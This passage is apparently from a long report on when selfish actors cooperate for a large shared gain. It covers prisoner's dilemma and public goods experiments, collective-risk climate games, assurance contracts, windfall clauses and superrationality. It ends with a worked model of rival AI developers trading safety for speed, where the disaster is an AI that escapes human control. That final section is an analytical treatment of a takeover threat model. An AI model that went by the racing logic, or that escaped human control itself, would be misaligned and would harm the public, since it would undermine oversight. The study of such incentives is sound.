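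However, raising R both widens the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual competition, R − P, and narrows the temptation, T − R. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They held R at 500 points and built eight games that combined high or low values of three quantities: the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual competition, the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and the risk of cooperating alone. Each quantity was a proportion, so multiplying all the payoffs by the same number would not have changed it.

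In one study, about 320 students and online workers played all eight games. Cooperation fell when the temptation was larger and rose when the gain from mutual cooperation was larger. In another, 1,609 online workers played just one game each. Temptation made no visible difference there, with about 55% cooperating whether T was 600 or 800. But when P was 200 instead of 400, which made mutual cooperation more valuable by comparison, cooperation rose from about 52% to 59%. The risk of cooperating alone had no significant effect in either study.

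So people respond most reliably to R − P, the one gap that should not affect a selfish player's choice in a prisoner's dilemma. This gives some support to the idea that a large shared gain will lead to cooperation, but less to the argument as stated, because the people it influenced were responding to something other than their own payoff. The effect was also modest. When the loss from failing to cooperate tripled, from 100 points to 300, only about one person in thirteen behaved differently.

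An earlier survey, Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), reached a different conclusion about risk. It pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. The risk of being the only one to cooperate best explained the variation in cooperation rates in games played once, while temptation best explained it in games repeated a fixed number of times. In a summary for an LSE blog, Mengel used this to explain behavior in *Golden Balls*, where a contestant facing a stealer gets nothing whether they split or steal.

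Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed Mengel's 73 games without repeated play against the same partner, keeping only the 36 that were strictly prisoner's dilemmas and in which taking turns at exploiting each other would not have paid better than mutual cooperation. Neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect in these games, but with so small a sample, the effect of risk may have been too weak to detect. Their own experiments are better evidence on this question because they varied one quantity at a time, whereas Mengel had to compare games from studies that also differed in other ways. Mengel's explanation remains plausible for a game like *Golden Balls*, where P equals S.

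### A larger return on each contribution

In the standard public goods experiment, each member of a group receives some tokens and can keep them or put them into a common account. A kept token is worth 1 to its owner. A token in the account pays a smaller amount, m, to every member of the group, including the contributor. If m is 0.3 and the group has ten members, a contributed token produces 3 in total but returns only 0.3 to the contributor. Here m corresponds to Δp × G and 1 corresponds to w, so a selfish player should contribute nothing as long as m is below 1.

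For *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988), R. Mark Isaac and James Walker ran this game with groups of four and groups of ten, and with m at 0.3 and 0.75, for ten rounds each. Contributions were much higher at 0.75, although a selfish player should have kept every token at either level. Contributions also tended to fall over the rounds.

A token contributed in a group of four with m at 0.75 produces a total benefit of 3, the same as in a group of ten with m at 0.3. If people had cared only about the total, both groups would have contributed about equally. The groups of four contributed considerably more, so the return to the contributor mattered. Benefit to other people also mattered, since with m at 0.3 the groups of ten gave more than the groups of four, and a larger group adds only benefit to others.

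Jennifer Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2003), a meta-analysis of 27 studies, found that a higher return generally raises contributions. On average, people contributed a little under two fifths of what they had. If every player were selfish and understood the rules well, contributions would stay at zero as m rose and then jump to 100% as it passed 1. Real contributions start well above zero and climb gradually. Using the inequality to predict them would give the right direction but badly underestimate how much people contribute when m is below 1.

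### How many of the players are selfish?

A selfish player could not gain by cooperating in any of the games so far, so anyone who cooperated had some other motive or had misunderstood the game. Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main explanation. Charness and colleagues found that players with higher scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, were more likely to cooperate, even though they expected less cooperation from others. Each additional 100 points went with an increase of nearly 3 percentage points in the likelihood of cooperating.

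The study in which people played eight games gives a rough idea of how motives vary. About a quarter of the students and 17% of the online workers competed every time, while 8% of the students and 13% of the online workers cooperated every time. The rest switched between the two. Some of those who always competed may have done so because they expected their partners to compete and saw no point in being exploited, so we can't assume they were all selfish in the sense the argument requires.

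These games are least informative about the people who most resemble a selfish actor. Those people didn't cooperate in any version, but they never had a selfish reason to, so we can't infer that they would refuse if a large shared outcome really did depend on them. Testing that requires games in which cooperating is sometimes in a player's own interest.

### Avoiding a loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game designed to imitate dangerous climate change. Six players started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint fund, and they could see what everyone had given in the previous round. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change.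 If it fell short, the players lost everything they had kept with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

If everyone gives an equal share of the target, €20, each player keeps the other €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player has €40 but may lose it, which leaves an average of €4, €20 or €36, depending on the probability of loss. The table also gives the ratio in the test for a player whose €20 decides whether the group succeeds, where w is €20 and G is the expected loss on the original €40.

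| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives | G/w | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 1.8 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0.2 | 0 of 10 |

Since Δp is 1 for this player, the inequality implies that she should pay if G/w is above 1. The results follow the same order. At 10%, the players in the groups that failed were not making a financial mistake, because they were better off taking the risk. At 50%, paying gained players nothing on average, although a cautious person might still have preferred a certain €20.

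The 90% version is puzzling because half the groups failed. Suppose a player could give only €20 or nothing, and thought the others would give either exactly €100 or too little. If she gave €20 and the group failed, she would be left with an average of €2 instead of €4. She loses so little because she would probably have lost the €20 anyway. She should therefore give if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the others will give the €100. If the other five choose independently, each needs only about a 64% chance of giving.

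According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, a later study of the same game, contributions rose when the risk was high, but groups often missed the target by a small margin. These groups had not given up early. They had contributed almost enough to remove the risk but still faced it.

Such a near miss is hard to explain as selfishness. If a group is €4 short in the last round, a player with €22 left can pay the missing €4 and keep €18 for certain. If nobody pays, she is left with €2.20 on average. Waiting is better for her only if she is more than 80% sure that someone else will pay. This is a game of chicken, and six people who can't talk may lose a shared outcome that was worth enough to each of them, either because they misjudge one another or because they refuse to make up for someone who has given less.

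*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a more recent experiment in which investing too little made a loss for everyone increasingly likely. Groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication made players who already wanted to cooperate more persistent when their group had fallen behind, but it made no difference to those identified as genuine free riders.

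### When the stakes are unequal

If people contributed in proportion to what they stood to lose, richer players would give more. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version of Milinski's game, with equal starting amounts and with amounts from €20 to €60. Missing the target would cost the richest player €54 on average if they had kept everything, and the poorest €18, but the poorer players still bore a disproportionate share of the effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor in the same kind of game.

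This is consistent with the inequality, since many ways of dividing the cost would leave every player better off than failure would. A rich player who expects the poor to pay has no selfish reason to stop them. It does show that a player with a larger G won't necessarily contribute more, so the largest firm or country may not take the lead just because it has the most to lose.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

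The players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't. When the threshold for catastrophe was certain, groups were almost sure to avoid it. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be didn't reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

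A simplified example shows why. Ten people will lose €15 each unless together they raise €100. If the others have given €90, the last person can save €15 by paying €10. The choice is the same if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, because the average is still €15.

Now suppose the loss is known, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €50 and €150. Each euro contributed within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which saves the contributor 15 cents on average and all ten people €1.50 in total. Nobody has a selfish reason to contribute, though everyone would like the others to. The catastrophe is just as bad as before, but Δp for a €10 contribution has fallen from 1, when it was pivotal, to 0.1.

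This is probably the most important experimental result for the argument, because the experiment changes the marginal effect without changing the size of the shared outcome. A purely selfish player should respond just as the groups did. The result also applies beyond climate change. In a game among selfish actors, saying that the threshold for a catastrophe is unknown can make players less careful. People who warn of catastrophes often say this, and they may expect it to frighten everyone into being more careful.

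### When everyone has to contribute

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested the weakest-link rule in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds. In each round, everyone privately chose a number from 1 to 7. Every player earned another 20 cents for each step up in the group's lowest number and lost 10 cents for each step up in their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1.

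Although nobody could free ride, all seven groups ended up with a lowest number of 1, most of them within a few rounds.

A player deciding between 7 and 1 gains 60 cents by choosing 7 if all the others do too, and loses 60 cents if even one of them chooses 1. So she needs to be more than 50% sure that everyone else will choose 7. In a group of 15, that means each of the other 14 has to be about 95% likely to choose 7, which nobody can expect of 14 strangers. A single partner only has to be more than 50% likely to choose it. Some of the same people later played in fixed pairs, and most of those pairs reached 7.

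The experimenters also ran a version in which choosing a high number cost nothing. This reduced w to zero, so any chance of raising the group's result was worth taking, and most people chose 7. When the cost came back, the lowest number in each group returned to 1. A very favourable ratio can therefore change behaviour even in a large group, at least while it lasts. But there is a wide gap between a ratio of 2 and no cost at all. If each step had been worth a thousand times what it cost, a player in a group of 15 would still have needed each of the others to be about 61% reliable.

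Martinez Martinez and Normann studied how the number of players affects cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Adding players can make cooperation harder to sustain as an equilibrium, and it can also make that equilibrium riskier to aim for. They held the first effect constant to study the added risk by itself. The same distinction applies to the weakest-link groups, where everyone choosing 7 was an equilibrium at every group size and only the risk of aiming for it changed.

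### Ratios that no laboratory has paid for

The ratio of G to w was 1.8 in the most dangerous version of Milinski's game and 2 in the weakest-link game. The argument is about ratios of hundreds or thousands, which experiments can't easily reach without making w trivial. An experimenter could offer a private prize of one cent and a shared payoff of $10, but the cent would tempt hardly anyone, and politeness or boredom could easily determine people's choices. With a private prize of $20, which people would notice, a ratio of 1,000 means that each member of a successful group gets $20,000, so a single success by six people would cost $120,000.

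Group size is another obstacle, because a marginal effect of 1/10,000 would normally require thousands of players. The argument is most in doubt when the payoff is enormous and the marginal effect is tiny.

Television game shows can offer larger prizes than university experiments. Van den Assem and colleagues calculate that the payouts alone would have cost £2.8 million if they had run *Golden Balls* as their own experiment. But the larger sums left the ratio between the payoffs unchanged. The contestants were also playing for money they had acquired during the show, just as Milinski's players were risking euros they had received that day. Someone who stands to lose her life or her country may be more careful than a student with a €40 windfall, or more afraid of being the only one to cooperate.

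## Changing the terms so that cooperation pays

If a selfish actor has good reason to compete, other people can sometimes change what it stands to gain or lose. They can lower the private prize, make the actor's contribution matter more, reduce T, raise S, or give it more reason to trust the others. Few arrangements do all of these at once. Raising S, the payoff for cooperating alone, can be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

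### Playing again

The standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is to repeat it. Suppose two players each cooperate until the other competes, and then compete in every later round. Let δ be the weight a player gives to payoffs in the next round compared with this one, which is the chance of another round, reduced by any preference for getting payoffs sooner.

A player who always cooperates gets R now, δR from the next round, δ²R from the one after that, and so on, for a total of R/(1 − δ). A player who competes gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

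R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

Repetition in effect lowers T, because a player who exploits a cooperator loses the gap between R and P in every later round. That gap made no difference in a single game. With R at 100 and P at 1, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.01 if T is 101, and at least 0.50 if T is 200. With R at a million and T just one higher, a δ of one in a million is enough. But if T is always twice R, δ has to be about a half however large R becomes.

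Competing in every round is still an equilibrium, so repetition turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, though one in which cooperating is usually worth the risk. If δ is 0.9, T is 200 and S is 0, starting by cooperating loses 1 against a player who always competes and gains 791 against one who reciprocates. It is worth trying if the chance that the other player will reciprocate is at least 0.13%. In large groups the threat of punishment is weaker, because members who stop cooperating to punish one cheat also punish everyone who kept cooperating.

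Repetition fails if the players know which round is the last. Nobody has a selfish reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. It also fails when one victory ends the game. Suppose the first player to compete wins permanently and collects T every round. The loser can never retaliate, so competing is worth T/(1 − δ) and cooperating R/(1 − δ), and competing is better at every value of δ. If an attempt to win can fail and leave both players with P from then on, an extremely patient player should still compete when T is 200 and the chance of success is above about one half.

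### Catching a breach in time

Verification can do for a single contest what the next round does for a repeated one. Suppose the other player has a probability d of discovering a breach early enough to start competing too. The cheat then gets P if the other player finds out and T otherwise, so cooperating is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, or

**d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

This is the same fraction as before. Inspectors need to catch only 1% of breaches when T is 101, but half when T is 200.

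Inspectors also have to be quick. Discovering a secret weapons programme after its owner has won changes nothing, and discovering it late may still leave the cheat with a head start. If a cheat who is caught still ends up with a payoff of 60 instead of 1, inspectors have to catch 71% of breaches.

Verification also raises S, because an actor that learns early that it is cooperating alone can stop before it loses much. In the stag hunt where S was −1,000, a player had to be 91% sure that its partner would cooperate. If early warning limits the loss to 10, the player needs to be only 10% sure.

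### Pledges that take effect together

A group can also agree that nobody has to contribute until enough people have promised to. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains this with a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. A lower dike is useless. The table shows the payoffs to one resident under three arrangements:

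| Arrangement | Helps alone (S) | Nobody helps (P) | Everybody helps (R) | Stays away while the others help (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people volunteer | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone volunteers | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Under the second arrangement, nobody can waste effort on a dike that will never be finished. S rises from −100 to 0, which would be enough to persuade residents who refuse to free ride but worry that their neighbours won't turn up. A selfish resident still prefers to stay at home while the others build, because T is still 950. Requiring everyone to volunteer reduces T to 0. If all the others have signed, the last signature determines whether the dike is built, so its marginal effect is 1.

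But everyone refusing to sign is still an equilibrium. If walking to the town hall takes any effort, a resident who expects even one refusal should stay at home. Unanimity is also hard to reach in large groups. If each of 1,000 people is 99.9% likely to sign, a pledge that needs all of them takes effect only 37% of the time.

Accepting fewer signatures makes the pledge less fragile but makes free riding possible again. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) calculates the effect for a case in which 1,000 people can each pledge $1, the pledge takes effect if 900 sign, and success is worth $9 to each person. Signing gains a person $8 if exactly 899 others sign, but loses them $1 if 900 or more others do. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, that probability is about 89.5%, and the pledge takes effect only about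 a third of the time.

If success were still worth $9 to each person and the group grew to 10,000, the same calculation would put the chance of success below one in 1,000. Forethought considers goods whose value to each person grows with the total amount spent, so in its model larger groups do better. Even so, the gains have to be enormous. With 100 million people, a pledge that costs $1 and is worth $90,000 to each person succeeds 99% of the time. If it is worth $900, it almost always fails. (The paper puts the chance of success at 0.001%, but its own equation gives about 0.1%, which is still very low.)

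### Paying people to sign

Tabarrok's own proposal, the *dominant assurance contract*, adds a payment for signing. An entrepreneur offers to provide the good if enough people agree to pay for it. If too few agree, those who signed pay nothing and the entrepreneur gives each of them a small bonus. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a person who signs pays $80 for a good worth $100 to them if the contract succeeds, and collects the bonus if it fails.

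When the contract requires every signature, signing is a dominant strategy. A signer gets the bonus if someone else refuses and gains $20 if everyone else signs, while a refuser gets nothing in either case. The bonus raises S above P, and unanimity keeps R above T, so nobody has to trust the others to sign. In theory everyone signs, so the entrepreneur never pays the bonus.

The result assumes the entrepreneur knows that every person asked values the good at more than its price. Tabarrok also considers the case where each person's valuation is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The most profitable contract then needs only about half of them to sign, and it succeeds about half the time. The entrepreneur's expected revenue, after bonuses, comes entirely from the chance that exactly enough people sign, because that is the only case in which losing any one signature would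 make the contract fail.

That chance shrinks as the group grows. Tabarrok's formula implies that profit rises only with the square root of the number of people, although he wrote that it rises in proportion to the number. The entrepreneur can expect a profit of about 2 from 100 people who value the good at a total of 50, and about 20 from 10,000 people who value it at a total of 5,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on LessWrong, similarly expresses doubt that such contracts can raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

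Laboratory results are more encouraging. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) found that bonuses for early contributors led people to give sooner and made fundraising more likely to succeed. In an experiment described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a project needed several owners to sell, and those who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, groups offered a bonus got enough owners to sell nearly twice as often as groups without one. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok presents this body of work as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 conclusion that no decentralised pricing system could provide the right amount of a public good.

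Forethought objects that the bonus applies only to failures, while the main temptation is to let a successful project go ahead without you. The objection is right about T, but a bonus can still raise the chance of success. In the example of 1,000 people and a threshold of 900, a ten-cent bonus raises it from about a third to about two fifths. Whoever offers the bonus must be ready to pay nearly $90 each time the pledge fails.

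### Rewards after the danger has passed

Penalties for competing lower w, and so do rewards for cooperating. In the group of 10,000, where cooperating costs 1 and returns 0.1, a fine of more than 0.9 makes competing the worse choice if everyone who competes is sure to be fined. If the authorities catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 9. Governments fund most public goods in a similar way, by punishing people who don't pay their taxes, but there is often no authority that can punish governments themselves.

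One suggestion in the LessWrong discussion about careers that might help prevent disasters is that, if humanity comes through safely, the survivors could reward the people who helped. The rewards would be generous enough to make helping worthwhile for each of them from the start.

A reward of this kind can do something that a larger G can't. The test multiplies G by an activist's tiny marginal effect, but she gets the reward only if she helps, so it counts with the full probability of success. If b is the reward and c is the chance that she will receive it after a success, she should help if

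Δp × G + p₁ × c × b > w.

The activist described earlier loses the equivalent of two years of life by helping and gains about 50 days. Suppose the chance of a good future is 0.2. If she were certain to be rewarded after a success, a reward worth a little over nine extra years would make up the difference. If she thought she had only a 10% chance of receiving it, the reward would have to be worth about 93 years. Both rewards are small compared with what a good future would already give her.

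The difficulty is c, because after a success the survivors already have everything the activists could give them, so selfish survivors would gain nothing by paying. One participant thought the chance of payment very small, because people would have to survive and a powerful group among them would have to want to reward past conduct or have bound itself to do so. Another replied that good futures are more likely where people have made such commitments, because those places overcome free riding. The reply has some merit, but a commitment can overcome free riding only if people already believe it, so it can't be what convinces them.

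It would also be very hard to tell who had helped. If a real contributor has a 60% chance of a reward and someone who only claims to have contributed has a 50% chance, only the 10-point difference gives anyone a reason to contribute. Promising a bigger reward would mostly attract more false claims.

### Promising to share the winnings

Competitors can also reduce the private prize by promising to give part of it away. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies commit now to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. They were mainly concerned with unemployment, inequality and social stability. In their provisional version, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

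A company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion a year. Since such profits are unlikely, the promise is cheap to make in advance. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that much by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines how the promise would affect a race in which developers can gain speed by neglecting safety. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. Now let the winner give half of the prize to causes that both developers value at 0.8 of what winning is worth. The winner's payoff falls to 0.9 and the loser's rises to 0.65. The gap between them falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the developers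 have less reason to take risks to win.

If the winner gives everything away, the winner and loser both get 0.8 and the gap between them disappears. In the model, nobody then gains by cutting corners, and the risk of disaster falls to zero. Without the clause, each developer in the typical two-developer case can expect only about 0.58, because some races end in disaster and each developer loses half of the races that don't. Both should therefore agree to donate the whole prize as long as they value the donations at more than about 0.6. The incentive to agree grows as the race becomes more dangerous.

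The clause in the model is itself a conditional pledge, since it binds only if all the competitors sign. A developer so far ahead that it can win without taking any risk has no reason to sign. Bova and colleagues argue that the clause is still credible because most developers would prefer it to no clause even after learning how far ahead or behind they were. But they are comparing a race in which everyone keeps the clause with one in which nobody has it. A developer that has already won safely would gain by keeping the money, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the clause by itself probably can't stop a company from deliberately breaking its commitment.

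*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that in practice the chief executive would decide where the donated money goes. A founder who runs a company and owns 10% of it would normally get 10% of the profits. If the company had to donate half its profits, the founder would keep 5% and might control another 50% for favourite causes. The founder's private prize could then be larger, and a rival who hated those causes would have more to fear from losing. The post suggests choosing the same beneficiaries for every company in advance. One commenter replied that the original proposals used a trust outside the company's control. The author answered that no company had set up a binding one.

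The Windfall Trust that the Future of Life Institute describes would partly do this by giving everyone born on Earth a claim on a common fund. A levy would also remove the need for companies to volunteer. In June 2026, according to Prospect, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy on AI companies, payable to the US government in shares. That would reduce the prize for investors in those companies but do little to reduce what one country could gain by beating another.

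### Choosing as one of many similar people

All of these arrangements change the payoffs or the rules. Some writers argue instead that selfish actors should cooperate under the existing rules because they resemble one another. Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known version of this argument in *Scientific American* in 1983. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives a simplified form of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose whether to add $2 to each other person's payoff or $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all compete.

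Competing is dominant because it always earns a player $5 more than cooperating. Hofstadter replied that rational people with the same information will reach the same answer, just as schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will agree. Everyone will therefore make the same choice, and they will all do better if they cooperate. He called this reasoning *superrationality*.

Cooperation can pay even if the participants aren't identical. If a player's cooperation raises the probability that each of the other nineteen cooperates by c, that player gains an extra 19 × $2 × c, or $38c, on average. This exceeds the $5 advantage of competing if c is above about 13%. In larger groups, a much weaker connection can be enough. In the group of 10,000, each member did better by 0.9 by competing. But if one member's cooperation makes each of the others a tenth of a percentage point more likely to cooperate,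 that member should cooperate.

This reasoning fails under *causal decision theory*, which holds that people should choose the act that will cause the best results. One player's choice does not cause the others' choices, and competing adds $5 whatever they choose. Under *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, and cooperating is good news about what similar people will do. Causal theorists take Δp to be the difference the actor brings about, while evidential theorists take it to be the difference between what the actor should expect after cooperating and after competing.

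Experiments can't settle the dispute. If someone cooperates with an exact copy of herself and both do well, a causal theorist can say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that the original would have done better by competing. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory more convincing, but still thinks that superrationality rarely applies to dealings between people on Earth. People usually have other evidence about one another and can retaliate or reward each other later.

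Better information can also remove the reason to cooperate. If a reliable informant tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will compete, her own choice gives her almost no further evidence about them. Oesterheld cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment with a similar pattern. In it, 97% of players competed when they knew their partner had competed, 84% when they knew their partner had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. The usual explanation is that people reason badly under uncertainty, but we would also expect this result if some players treated their own choice as evidence of their partner's.

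When Hofstadter invited twenty friends and colleagues to play, fourteen competed and six cooperated. One of them, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did. Since he felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, he predicted that about a third of the others would. He then calculated that he would do better by competing, so he competed. He used his similarity to the others to predict their choices, but then made his own choice as if that similarity didn't matter.

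### Becoming someone others will cooperate with

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier gave selfish people a reason to cooperate that works through ordinary cause and effect. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever pays best at each choice. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by exploiting them, and competes with everyone else. If people can judge one another's dispositions better than chance, constrained maximisers find partners and often exclude straightforward maximisers.

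How well constrained maximisers must judge others depends on the payoffs. Suppose they make up half the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability a, and a straightforward maximiser fools one of them with probability b. If R is 100, T is 200, P is 1 and S is 0, a must be slightly more than twice b for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. If T is 101, a has to be only about 2% larger than b. Trustworthiness is therefore easier to justify on selfish grounds when the shared gain is large compared with the temptation.

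Critics reply that this shows it pays to *seem* trustworthy, and that a selfish person who could fake it would do even better. Even if it pays to acquire a trustworthy disposition, an actor may have no selfish reason to act on it once its partner has cooperated and can't undo it. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Others think it can be worth becoming someone who will sometimes act irrationally.

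Gauthier's and Hofstadter's arguments both require a connection between the players' choices. Gauthier's relies on the partner detecting a player's disposition and responding to it, while Hofstadter's relies on similar reasoning producing similar choices. Neither argument gives a selfish actor any reason to cooperate with a partner who would cooperate no matter what.

### What a million people could fund together

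*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* extends Hofstadter's idea to beings we can never meet. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many beings who reason much as we do. On the evidential view, someone who promotes what all these beings value gains evidence that the others are doing the same.

Forethought applies this to *moral public goods*, things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, so if they choose separately, they all choose simulations. If they all switched, each would get a million galaxies of civilisations instead of one galaxy of simulations,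 and so would be a thousand times better off.

The people in this example are not purely selfish, because they place some value on what happens in galaxies they will never visit. If they placed none, they would have no more reason to contribute alongside a million others than alone. But the paper shows that very little concern for others may be needed when enough people can coordinate. This doesn't hold for every kind of preference. Many people today seem to give away a fixed share of their money however much good it would do, and coordination wouldn't lead them to give more.

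The paper's authors at first hoped that advanced technology would let people arrange this through voluntary contracts. They now doubt it, partly because of the problems with pledges and partly because technology might create new ways to free ride. If people could alter their own values, someone who expected an agreement to fund flourishing civilisations could stop caring about them beforehand. The organisers would then leave this person out, knowing they would refuse to pay, and the others would still fund the project the person originally wanted. Everyone has the same incentive, so the agreement might have no members left. The organisers could commit in advance to asking everyone who had *ever* cared, but then organisers and free riders would race to commit first. For now, the authors prefer governments that can tax people, with power widely shared.

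Evidential cooperation would avoid the free rider problem, because someone who withholds a contribution should expect similar people to withhold theirs. In the example, a person values the common good only a thousandth as much as the private one. If their choice makes each similar being 1% more likely to contribute, there must be more than about 100,000 such beings for contributing to be worthwhile. The paper's authors disagree about how often beings who reason alike would also want the same private goods. The more often they do, the less there is to gain from cooperating, because the others would already be building the simulations the person wants.

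## A full worked case: rival developers of advanced AI

When rival developers race to build advanced AI, the same project produces both the private prize and the shared outcome. Whoever finishes first may win a great deal, but everyone suffers if the AI escapes human control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this race with a model simple enough to solve by hand.

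There are n teams. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

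Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that μ is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. If both take complete precautions, they score −0.3 and −0.5, and the more capable team wins safely. If the weaker team lowers its safety to 0.7, it scores −0.2 and wins instead, with a 30% chance of disaster. Skipping precautions can add at most 1 to a team's score, so it matters less when μ is large and capability decides most races.

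### How much safety a selfish team chooses

Armstrong and colleagues begin with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They think this is close to the position of AI researchers, who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

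1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The team gains ε × se/μ.
2. If it would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, and

**s = μ/(en).**

When μ is at least en, every team takes complete precautions. When μ is smaller, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and two teams, this probability is 50% at e = 1 and zero at e = 0.5. With five teams, it is 80% at e = 1, 60% at e = 0.5, and zero only when e is 0.2 or less.

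This is the test from the start of the report in another form. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, so each unit of safety it adds raises the chance of a safe outcome by 1/n. A safe success is worth 1, and being first adds e. With μ = 1, teams take full precautions when 1/e is at least n, just as G/w had to exceed 1/Δp. The claim that selfish developers will be careful because a good outcome is worth so much to them therefore depends on e being small, and e must be smaller the more teams there are. If being first added only a thousandth of the value of a safe success, up to a thousand teams would take full precautions.

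We can get a rough value for e from the earlier figures on wealth. Take the pie that grows a thousandfold, let the winner have 90% of it, and use Jones's two utility curves, on which being dead is worth 0. The answer depends heavily on what the winner leaves for the loser:

| What the loser ends up with | e with logarithmic utility | e with bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the new total | 0.16 | 0.0006 |
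| What it has today | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Nothing it values | 1 | 1 |

With five teams and μ = 1, a loser who gets a tenth would be careful under either curve, while one who gets none of the growth would be careful only under the bounded curve. These values of e cover only material wealth, and e is higher for anyone who wants to rule or fears being ruled.

### What the teams know about each other

Suppose now that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team can win only if all the others are weaker still, so extra risk rarely costs it anything, and it cuts its precautions deeply. In equilibrium a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. When μ is below en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is

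1 − (μ × n)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

If capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead L over the second team. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − L, which would make winning worth less than s − L, while losing is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when L is at least se, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as L/e without being overtaken. At e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

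The table gives the overall probability of disaster with μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
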